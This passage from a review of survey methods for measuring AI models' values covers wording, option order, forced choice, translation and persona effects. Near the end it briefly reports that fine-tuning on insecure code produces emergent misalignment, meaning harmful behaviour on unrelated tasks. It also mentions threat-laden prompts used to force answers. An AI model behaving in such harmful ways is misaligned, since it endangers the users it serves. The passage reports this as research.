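Some rewordings also change the meaning slightly. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in 2022 Google's LaMDA gave different replies when asked whether family was "important", "not important" or "unimportant". A person might also hear "How unimportant is family to you?" as a hint that the questioner expects a low answer.

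#### Evidence that large models are consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. Large models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, were at least as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 people who answered the same kind of questions.

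Moore and colleagues' comparison of models with people is less even than it sounds, because they recorded a person's answer as yes or no but used the probabilities that a model gave to each answer. A person who switches from yes to no therefore gets the maximum inconsistency score. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 has also changed its most likely answer, but its score is less than a sixth of the person's.

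The chat models were less consistent on some topics than on others. Llama 3's inconsistency score across related questions was 0 for women's rights and about 0.4 for euthanasia, where the maximum was 0.46. People were also inconsistent about euthanasia, which can be reasonable, since someone may think it wrong and still want it to be legal.

Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones, though a tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of this. Among the questions in English about the United States, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94 per cent of the uncontroversial questions but 65 per cent of the controversial ones. A model that answered "yes" to everything would therefore look more consistent on the uncontroversial topics, even if it had no position on any of them.

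Moore and colleagues also added the names of values to items from Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. The names of unrelated values changed the answers more than the name of the value the item was meant to measure.

### Order and labels of the options

Researchers often label the options with letters or numbers and ask the model to reply with a label. The model assigns each label some probability regardless of the answer next to it. It may also favour a position in the list, such as the first or the last.

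Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US census survey. They presented the options in every possible order, up to a limit of 5,000 orders per question (50 for OpenAI's models), and defined a model's bias towards the letter A as

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

where P("A") is the average probability of the label A over all orders and k is the number of options. A model that ignores the labels scores 0. With two options, a model that always replies "A" scores 0.5.

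Every model had a substantial bias, and many of the smaller ones gave nearly all their probability to one letter. The preference for A remained when option A was not listed first, so the models were responding to the letter as well as the position.

Averaging over all answer orders removes a model's bias towards a particular option letter. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 whatever answer it stands for. "Yes" then gets 0.8 when it is option A and 0.2 when the researcher swaps the two answers. The average of 0.5 correctly shows no preference between them. If "yes" got 0.9 and 0.4 instead, the average of 0.65 would indicate a real leaning towards "yes".

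When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged in this way, the base models (those not further trained as assistants) divided their probability almost evenly among the options on every question. The assistants' answers varied more. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to the census results, but on 19 of the 25 questions they were still closer to an even split.

The questions were about things such as sex, income and health insurance, which a language model doesn't have, so an even split is a sensible answer. But the researchers found a related pattern in opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey, where models appeared most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. A model's similarity to a country may therefore partly reflect how divided that country is.

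This result also suggests a different interpretation of Moore and colleagues' finding that base models are more consistent than the assistants made from them. A model that gives every option the same probability is perfectly consistent even though it favors none of them.

Order effects persist in newer models. In Jung and colleagues' study of 17 models, reversing the order of the answer options changed about four in ten answers to the moral foundations questionnaire.

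### Direction of the scale and form of the reply

The options on a Likert scale have a natural order, so researchers seldom shuffle them, but they still have to choose which end comes first. Published versions of Schwartz's portraits differ on this. A model that favours low numbers, or the first option, will seem to identify with the portraits more if 1 means "very much like me" than if 1 means "not like me at all".

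A related choice is whether the model replies with a number or with the full text of the answer. To reply with a number, the model has to connect each digit with the answer listed beside it. If that connection is weak, its choice depends more on how common each digit is in general. A text reply states the answer directly, although common phrases may have an advantage over rare ones.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the effects of scale direction and response format on five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' dataset, all with four ordered answers and data from the same 15 countries. For example, one version of a question about the importance of religion in the respondent's life numbered the answers from 1 ("very important")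 to 4 ("not at all important"), and the other reversed the numbers. Separately, the prompt asked for either the number alone or the exact text of the option. The researchers ran each prompt three times at temperature 0 and averaged the results.

All five models' answers changed significantly with the format. When Khan and colleagues converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, the average shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries, which was 0.114.

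One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a shift of 0.114 results if about a third of the answers move one step in the same direction. That is enough to undermine comparisons with countries. If two research teams numbered their scales differently, that alone could make one model look more religious than another by as much as one country typically differs from the rest.

The figure of 0.114 describes differences between national averages, which are much smaller than differences between individuals, so the result doesn't show that the models' answers varied more than people's do. It also doesn't show what caused the shifts, because reversing the scale changed both the position of each answer and its number. Listing the answers in reverse while keeping each one's original number would separate the two possible causes.

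### Forced answers, neutral options and free text

Most value questionnaires require the respondent to choose one of the listed answers. Many chatbots reply that they have no personal opinions, so researchers often add an instruction to choose anyway. This instruction can change the answer as well as the format, because it overrides what the model would otherwise do.

Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the Political Compass propositions with the four answer options but did not tell them to pick one. GPT-4 gave no valid answers, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, answered only 75.8 per cent of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals.

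The researchers then tried stronger wording, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6 per cent of the propositions under every forcing prompt, while GPT-4 gave almost none under any of them. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A study that keeps only valid answers would therefore rank the models partly on answers to different questions.

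Röttger and colleagues obtained free-text answers by asking GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write, for example, a blog post about each proposition, still with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human judgements in at least 99 per cent of a sample. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed under most of the free-text prompts. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so at least one format must have systematically shifted the answers, either multiple choice towards agreement or free text towards disagreement.

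Moore and colleagues found that larger models' multiple-choice answers agreed fairly well with their free-text answers. More capable models may be more reliable at choosing the answer label that matches the position they would argue for.

#### Offering indifference

Leaving out a neutral option can create a ranking where the model would otherwise express none. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another, and concluded that it valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, in both orders and three times each, using a four-point scale that required a preference and a five-point scale that added "no preference" in the middle.

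GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the original ranking came largely from the way the question was asked. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have learned to answer "no preference" about the value of human lives, as a developer would want, even if a forced choice would bring out weak leanings. People can also call two options equal and still favour one when they have to pick. Under either explanation, a ranking from forced choices should be reported with how often the model would have declined to choose if allowed.

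Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and the first moral foundations questionnaire have no middle answer, but the second moral foundations questionnaire does. This could explain some of the difference between a model's scores on the two moral foundations questionnaires.

### Short and long replies

When a model answers at length, the arguments it writes before stating a position make some conclusions more likely than others. This does not happen when the model answers with a single digit, unless it reasons first.

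*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long replies from five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the short replies, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action was linked to a set of values, and an algorithm for rating online game players turned the choices into scores for 301 values. For the long replies, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on their most preferred values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

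The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Training the models as assistants improved the agreement a little. Scores from replies with 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than either did with scores from replies with 5 arguments.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. An argument may come first because it is obvious or easy to state rather than because the model prefers the value behind it. Random variation also lowers correlations. If each set of scores had a reliability of 0.5, their expected correlation would be only 0.5 even if the underlying preferences were identical.

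Khan and colleagues found a large effect of reasoning in a different task, where models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning changed the ratings more than any other variation they tried, at least for letters that contrasted long-term and short-term thinking. Whether the scale had four, five or six points made little difference. However, the instructions were to reason first, but the prompt's template placed the rating before the reasoning, so the reasoning may have come too late to influence some of the ratings.

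### Language

Translation changes every word of the prompt, so all the effects of paraphrasing can occur at once. A translated item may not mean quite the same as the original, and the equivalent of "describes me extremely well" may be stronger or weaker. Training text in different languages also comes largely from different societies, whose members may disagree about authority or purity. Models are trained on much more English text than text in most other languages, and may follow instructions less reliably in those languages.

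Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the second moral foundations questionnaire to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. She compared their scores with the human answers that Atari and colleagues had collected in the same languages. The models' moral profiles varied considerably between languages. Some models adapted to cultural contexts, while others showed biases that Aksoy attributes to the mix of languages in their training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (September 2025) also found differences among the six languages it studied.

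Whether differences in rankings between languages are errors depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the aim is to find a single set of priorities for the model, the ranking should not depend on the language of the prompt. Moore and colleagues take this view, reasoning that a person fluent in several languages will answer translations of a question similarly. But a company that offers a chatbot in Japan may want to know what the model says in Japanese, and would need a ranking obtained in that language.

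It is also hard to tell whether a difference between languages comes from culture or just from wording. Suppose a model's loyalty score moves by 0.5 points when the questionnaire changes from English to Japanese. If two English paraphrases differ by 0.4, wording alone could account for most of that shift. Researchers therefore need to test several wordings in each language before they can interpret a difference between languages.

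Moore and colleagues found that large models were relatively consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Most of their questions allowed only support or opposition as answers, so a model's opinion could become stronger or weaker without changing its most likely answer, whereas the same shift could change its score on a five-point questionnaire.

### When answers change but the ranking doesn't

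Most of these studies count changed answers, but that count is a poor guide to changes in a ranking. The invented example below shows three values with three items each, in the original wording and in three altered versions. Means are in brackets.

| Value | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5, 5, 4 (4.67) | 5, 4, 5 (4.67) | 6, 6, 5 (5.67) | 5, 5, 4 (4.67) |
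| Security | 4, 4, 5 (4.33) | 4, 5, 4 (4.33) | 5, 5, 6 (5.33) | 5, 5, 5 (5.00) |
| Power | 2, 1, 2 (1.67) | 1, 2, 2 (1.67) | 3, 2, 3 (2.67) | 2, 1, 2 (1.67) |
| Answers changed | | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

In version 1, two thirds of the answers change, but the changes cancel out within each value. In version 2, every answer rises by one point and the order of the values stays the same. In version 3, only two answers change. Both are for security, and they rise enough to move it into first place.

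The order of two values therefore depends on the gap between them and on the difference between their shifts. Suppose a rewording shifts each item's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With three items per value, the change in the gap between two values has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(2/3), or about 0.49. A gap of 0.33, like the one between benevolence and security, would reverse in about a quarter of rewordings. The gap of 2.67 between security and power would practically never reverse.

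Rewording Schwartz's portraits would therefore probably leave power near the bottom of newer models' rankings, but it could easily reorder the values at the top, whose scores are close together.

A systematic bias can reorder even widely separated values if it affects them unequally. All of Schwartz's portraits use the same scale in the same direction, so a preference for the first option moves every value the same way, except where answers reach the end of the scale. World Values Survey items are more vulnerable because the first option is "very important" in the importance questions but "never justifiable" on the justifiability scale. A model that favours first options will seem to care more about friends and work and to be less tolerant of abortion. This raises values scored from the importance questions and may lower those scored from the justifiability questions.

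#### Comparisons between models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that broader conclusions can hold when the format changes. The study compared nine models with the American public on 1,498 opinion questions, then repeated the analysis with the answer options in random order. Similarity to the public fell slightly for all the models, but the main patterns held. For example, in the original order, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 for similarity to very conservative Americans and 0.711 for very liberal ones. With shuffled options, the scores were 0.639 and 0.703.

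Santurkar and colleagues also changed the instructions before each question, using a subset of 500 questions, and report that the relative ranking of the models stayed the same. Their figures support this only for large differences. Five models scored well above the other four under every prompt, but adding an example of a completed question almost reversed the order of the top five. OpenAI's small model ada fell from first place to fifth even though its score rose from 0.826 to 0.832, because the other four improved more. The five scores were so close that small changes decided their order, as with neighbouring values in one model's profile.

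### Counterbalancing and averaging

The simplest remedy for a lean towards one end of the scale is to run the questionnaire in both directions. Suppose a model's answer to an item would be *v* without any lean, and the lean adds *b* points in one direction. After the researcher reverses the scale and converts the answers back, the same lean subtracts *b* points. The average is

[(v + b) + (v − b)] / 2 = v

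and the difference between the two results, 2*b*, shows how strong the lean was.

This averaging works only if the lean is constant. On a six-point scale, a model with *v* = 5 and a lean of 2 points can't answer 7, so it answers 6 in one direction and 3 in the other, which averages to 4.5 instead of 5. A model that always chooses the first option averages 3.5 on every item, so all its values tie. The tie correctly reflects that its answers don't depend on the items, but a researcher who reports only the average might mistake it for moderate support for every value.

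When the options have no natural order, researchers can average the model's responses over different arrangements. Six options have 720 possible orders, but rotating the list puts each option in each position once with only six orders. Averaging over these six cancels a preference for a position, and also a preference for a label if the labels stay in place while the options rotate.

Averaging over paraphrases is useful for a different reason. More runs of one prompt reduce the random variation but leave the effect of its wording untouched. If V_wording is the variance between wordings and V_runs the variance between runs, the error variance of an average over *m* wordings with *n* runs each is

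V_wording / m + V_runs / (m × n)

If the variance between wordings is 0.16 and the variance between runs of the same wording is 0.25, a hundred runs of one wording give a standard error of about 0.40 points. Ten runs of each of ten wordings reduce the standard error to about 0.14 with the same number of model calls.

An average can hide large differences between a model's answers to different wordings. If a model answers a tradition item with 2 under five wordings and 6 under five others, its mean is 4, the same as that of a model that answers 4 every time. Liu, Maturi and colleagues averaged the answers to their eight prompts, but they also published how often answers differed between prompts, so readers can check for this. For a ranking, the most useful addition to the average is the share of wordings under which each value came first, second and so on.

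Averaging also can't remove a flaw that all the wordings share. If ten paraphrases of a portrait of an ambitious person every time ask how much that person is "like you", a model that denies having ambitions will give low answers to all of them. Averaging a forced answer with a free-text reply that supports the opposite position makes little sense, because the average describes neither response.

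With so many formats available, a researcher could find one that produces almost any order among closely ranked values. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design before collecting any answers, as many social scientists now do.

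## Effects of an assigned persona

Respondents rate how much the person in each of Schwartz's portraits is "like you". A researcher can decide who "you" is by giving the model a persona, a character or identity that it must answer as, and this often changes the ranking. Across 15 models in a study by Costa, Alves and Vicente, purity had the lowest average score of the five moral foundations (1.95 out of 5) when the models answered without a persona, and the second highest (4.40) when they played one particular character.

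### Whose values the answers describe

Whether a change in the model's stated value ranking under a persona counts against the questionnaire depends on what a researcher takes the model to be. On one view, the model is a single respondent with its own priorities, and assigning it a persona is only a request to act. The questionnaire given without a persona should then produce a coherent profile that differs between runs only by chance, while answers in character would show how well the model imitates other people.

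On another view, the model can simulate many respondents. It learned from text by a huge number of people, and the prompt determines which of them it imitates. A questionnaire without a persona describes nobody in particular, so the answers may be inconsistent. But if the prompts describe many different people, the answers should vary as real people's do, with the same correlations between values.

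A model answering without an assigned persona may also be simulating a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, when they are trained on a large body of text. Post-training, which turns the model into a chatbot, then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a questionnaire given without a persona should again produce a coherent profile, but the profile would be the Assistant's, and more training or a different prompt could replace it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this default character to a direction in a model's internal activity and describes the model's position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can move the model away from the Assistant.

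### Five prompts and Schwartz's circle

Rozen and colleagues tested whether models resemble one respondent or many. They gave the 57-item portrait questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2, using five prompts:

- **Plain.** The prompt contains only the instructions.
- **Name.** The model answers as someone with a given title and surname.
- **Demographic.** The model answers as someone with a randomly chosen age, gender, occupation and hobby.
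- **Generated persona.** The model answers as a person it has already described in two or three sentences.
- **Value anchor.** The model answers "as a person that is", followed by a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

The researchers ran each prompt 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at temperature 0.7. They averaged the centred scores, ranked the 19 values and compared this ranking with the one from the large human sample that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also used. Spearman's correlation was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but very low for GPT-4 with the plain prompt.

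Rankings with a correlation of 0.8 can still differ clearly on individual values. People ranked protecting nature twelfth, while GPT-4 with value anchors at temperature 0 ranked it fourth. People ranked hedonism ninth, while five of the six models ranked it between thirteenth and sixteenth.

An average over 300 runs can also match the human average even if no single run resembles a person. Rozen and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across the runs. Multidimensional scaling turns such correlations into a map on which closely correlated values lie near each other. On the human map, the values form Schwartz's circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one, then added up the squared distances between matching points. The table gives these totals at temperature 0.7. A total of 0 would be a perfect match.

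| Model | Plain | Name | Demographic | Generated persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

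The value anchor gave the best fit, or came within 0.02 of it, for every model. Its advantage was large for Gemini and Llama but negligible for Gemma, where a name or a few demographic details did about as well.

#### Why the plain prompt failed

Two values can correlate across runs only if their scores vary. With the plain prompt, the models tended either to give almost the same answers every time or to answer the three items for a value inconsistently. When answers barely vary, the correlations depend on a few stray ratings. Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score in every run at temperature 0, so their correlations could not be calculated.

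Rozen and colleagues conclude that models cannot be treated as individuals with coherent value priorities, but only part of their evidence supports this. A person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times would also give similar answers each time, and those answers would probably not form a circle, because the circle describes how people differ from one another. A single respondent or a default character can therefore be expected to produce nearly identical runs. The inconsistent answers to questions about the same value are better evidence that a model behaves like neither, but they come only from models that are now old.

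#### How one named value moves the others

Naming a value raised its score and those of its neighbours on the circle, and lowered the scores of the values opposite. When Rozen and colleagues lined up the results so that the named value was always at the same point, the scores followed a smooth wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

This wave is enough to produce the circle. Suppose that naming the value at angle φ changes the score of the value at angle θ by

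*a* cos(θ − φ)

where *a* is the strength of the effect. If the named values are spread evenly around the circle and nothing else varies, the correlation between two values separated by an angle δ is cos δ. With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart have a correlation near 0, and those on opposite sides have one near −1.

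The increases and decreases also cancel out over a full set of anchors, so the average ranking still reflects the model's general leanings. Power can therefore come last even though the model was told to value it in some runs.

The researchers chose evenly spread anchors, but the relations between the values came from the models. A high score for the value named in the prompt is unsurprising, since phrases such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution" nearly repeat the questionnaire. Changes in the scores for values the prompt did not mention are more informative, because they show that the models have learned which values tend to go together. They do not show whether the models learned this from how people write or from published accounts of Schwartz's theory.

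All the items shared one prompt, so the model's earlier answers may have made its later ones more coherent with them. Rozen and colleagues repeated the test on the Llama models with the items in sequence, and value anchors again fitted best. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which simulates respondents to the European Social Survey, avoids any influence from earlier answers by asking each question in a fresh conversation.

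*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, describes the human-like structure as a finding about models under one prompt. That is fair, but the effect isn't confined to the original six models. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven open models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, benevolence or another of the ten basic values. The human-like circle of values appeared in all seven, and its similarity to the human map ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

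The named value also affected answers to questionnaires about charity, donations, helping, everyday behaviour and personality. Yehudai and colleagues compared how values related to these answers in the models and in people. The average correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.46 for Llama 3 8B to 0.68 for Qwen3-235B. A persona's effect on questionnaire answers may not extend to other tasks.

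Yehudai and colleagues cite research finding that up to 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value, so a population made only of respondents anchored to one value is artificial. The simulated populations resembled people slightly more when the model without an anchor represented those without a dominant value, with an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.79 when all ten anchors had equal weight.

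### One hundred characters and five moral foundations

A model's answers may differ from one assigned persona to another, and they may also vary when the model plays the same persona again. Costa, Alves and Vicente measured both effects in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, first released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. In the revised version, 15 models played each of 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora, and answered each of the 30 moral foundations items ten times per persona. The models saw one item at a time and gave the rating before any reasoning.

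Let *u* be the standard deviation of the repeated answers to one item by one character, and *s* the standard deviation of the characters' mean answers to one item. Then

robustness R = 1 / (average of *u* over all characters and items)

susceptibility S = average of *s* over all items

The table shows an invented example with two characters, two items and three repeats.

| Item | Soldier: answers | Mean | *u* | Artist: answers | Mean | *u* | *s* |
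|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Care | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.71 |

The average of *u* is 0.5, so R is 2. S is the average of *s*, which is 1.41. If the artist had answered the authority item with 2 every time, R would have risen to 4 and S would have stayed the same.

The results below show the range within each model family, with the average *u* recalculated from the published robustness.

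| Family | Models | Robustness | Average *u* | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 2 | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2 | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) | 5 | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama 4 | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

The Claude models almost never varied their answers while playing a given character, but their answers differed between characters about as much as those of most other models. A model can therefore be "robust" in this sense without keeping its own values in every character it plays.

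Taking the inverse also exaggerates the differences between the most consistent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 108 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92, but their average standard deviations were 0.009 and 0.011 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The low temperature of 0.1 also reduces variation, so an answer can look consistent even when another was nearly as likely.

A persona can change which foundations rank first and last. Without one, the models on average ranked fairness first (4.41), care second (4.11) and purity last. With the character who raised purity to 4.40, authority rose from 2.55 to 4.58 and ranked first, while fairness fell to 3.61 and ranked last. Another character put loyalty first. In the study's first version, average susceptibility was 0.42 for fairness and 0.48 for care, but between 0.70 and 0.76 for the other three foundations. Care and fairness were already near the top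 of the scale, so personas had little room to raise them.

The first version also reported that more robust models tended to be more susceptible. The revision used a somewhat different set of models and found that robustness and susceptibility were largely unrelated.

### Whether training explains the difference

Costa and colleagues infer that post-training is the main influence on robustness and pre-training the main influence on susceptibility. Model family accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in robustness, while model size had no systematic effect. Susceptibility varied much less between models, and differences between families were not statistically significant. Pre-training texts overlap between companies, which could explain their models' similar susceptibility.

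Family still explains about 97 per cent of the variance when the calculation uses the average standard deviations instead of their inverse, so taking the inverse does not create the family pattern in robustness. But models from one company share pre-training data, design and software as well as post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

The evidence on susceptibility is weaker. Model family accounted for 54 per cent of its variance (p = 0.137). With 15 models in six families, chance would produce about 36 per cent on average, and a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. The models also answered the same items while playing the same characters, so any model that understands the character descriptions might give similar answers, whichever stage of training gave it that ability.

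Training an existing model further is a more direct test, because its pre-training stays the same. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared three versions each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5: the original, one trained further on insecure code, and one trained further on secure code. Training on insecure code is known to cause harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

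Training on insecure code reduced robustness by 75 per cent on average, and training on secure code reduced it by 60 per cent. Later training can therefore change robustness, as Costa and colleagues proposed, but most of the loss occurred even when the code was harmless. Susceptibility rose by 70 per cent on average after training on insecure code. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on a personality questionnaire, where its susceptibility rose by 88 per cent with insecure code and 1 per cent with secure code.

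Pre-training therefore doesn't permanently determine a model's susceptibility. The size of the increase in susceptibility is less informative, because part of it probably came from more extreme answers. The share of GPT-4o's moral foundations ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent. Milder training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice raised susceptibility in two Qwen models by only 4 to 16 per cent.

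Ordinary post-training can also change how strongly a persona affects a model's answers. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after post-training. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its risk tolerance, and measured the effect on the log odds of choosing answer A over answer B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). The average effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size before.

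Some of that growth may just reflect greater confidence. Doubling all the log odds doubles every persona effect but leaves the most likely answers unchanged, so it would barely affect susceptibility measured at temperature 0.1. But greater confidence cannot explain uneven changes. In the model OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The proposal that pre-training is the main influence on susceptibility is at best incomplete.

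### Whether persona effects carry over

Zhou and colleagues used 57 attributes to test whether a persona's measured effects on one model's answers also apply to other questions or models. For each model, they estimated from 181 questions how post-training had changed each attribute's effect, then predicted the effects on 45 new questions. In six of the seven models, these predictions were more accurate than those from a single multiplier for all attributes, but only two of the improvements passed the strictest statistical test. The improvements were also modest. In OLMo-3, where the evidence was strongest, the typical error fell from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds.

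Patterns learned from one model transferred poorly to others. When Zhou and colleagues applied patterns to a different model, adjusting only their overall strength, the patterns predicted worse than the single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. Rewording the prompt also made the patterns less useful, although changing only the prompt's worked examples often did not.

A trait had far less effect as part of a detailed profile than on its own. In models without post-training, adding the trait to a full description, or replacing one detail with it, had only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect the trait had alone. An experiment that describes someone only as religious may therefore greatly overstate how much religion would change the answers of a simulated person whose profile also includes a job, a family and a history.

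Large persona effects do not necessarily match real differences between groups of people. On questions from American surveys, models correctly predicted which of two groups was more likely to give a particular answer in 57 to 70 per cent of cases. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent of cases, and two halves of the human sample agreed in 95 per cent.

### Role play, personalisation and prediction

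A model given a description of a person can answer a user who is that person, answer as that person, or predict what that person would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared these three tasks on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using 13 combinations of language and country. The English prompts for the three tasks were, respectively, "I am from [country]", "Answer as if you are from [country]" and "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?"

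The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answer to the distribution of answers in the country, compared with asking the same question in English without mentioning a country. Distance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | User from the country | Model as a person from the country | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
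| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, but the improvement was limited. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the distance from 0.343 to 0.270. The distance could not have fallen to zero, because a single answer cannot match a divided population. Gemini's figure for prediction leaves out the 21 per cent of questions for which it gave no usable answer.

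These figures understate how much the models' answers changed, because many changes did not bring the answers closer to the country's. Claude's answers moved by 0.150 when the user named a country and by 0.209 when the task was prediction, but they came closer to the country's answers by almost the same amount in both cases. With only one answer per question and prompt, random variation may account for some of the movement.

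The three tasks produce different kinds of evidence. A prediction shows the answers a model attributes to other people. Role play combines such a prediction with the model's way of performing a character. The answer to a user from Jordan shows how the model responds to that user. The prompts did not separate the tasks perfectly, since even the prediction prompt ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure.

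A model still has a distinct value profile when it is given no persona. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave a survey of cultural values to JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options and never writes text. Without a persona, its English profile was 61.5 points from the average of its American personas and 111.0 from that of its Saudi personas. Almost all of the 61.5 points lay in directions unrelated to the difference between the two nationalities, so the default was not just a weaker version of the American persona. The default-character view predicts a distinct default profile, but JEV has no chatbot character, so such a profile can arise without one.

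## Effects of the surrounding conversation and task

Unlike a rewording test, a context test keeps the question the same and changes what surrounds it. For example, the researcher asks the question after a conversation about chess, or as part of a task such as writing a news article. Neither context gives a person a reason to change their values.

Changing the surrounding conversation is a harder test than paraphrasing the question. A model computes each answer from all the text in its context, and a conversation can add thousands of words to that text, while a paraphrase changes only a few. Context tests are also closer to ordinary use, because people seldom ask a model a value question in an empty conversation. They ask for advice while planning a funeral, or for an essay that has to take a side. A ranking from an empty conversation is useful to them only if it stays the same in conversations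 like these.

Unlike a chat about chess, some contexts give a model a reason to answer differently. The 625 backgrounds that Zhang and colleagues used described hardship and risk, and in their studies, Rozen, Costa and their colleagues used personas to make the model answer as someone else.

### Ipsative and rank-order stability

Psychologists measure the stability of values in two ways. Ipsative stability compares one respondent's order of values in two contexts. Rank-order stability takes a single value and compares the order of several respondents on it in two contexts. If x(i, v, c) is the centred score of respondent *i* on value *v* in context *c*, then between contexts *c* and *d*

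ipsative stability of *i* = correlation, across values, of x(i, v, c) with x(i, v, d)

rank-order stability of *v* = correlation, across respondents, of x(i, v, c) with x(i, v, d)

Researchers average both figures over all pairs of contexts, and usually average rank-order stability over the values too.

In the invented example below, a model plays three characters. Each cell gives a character's centred scores for benevolence, security and power, in that order.

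| Character | After jokes | After chess | After history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 1.2, 0.2, −1.4 | 1.0, 0.0, −1.0 | −1.0, 0.0, 1.0 |
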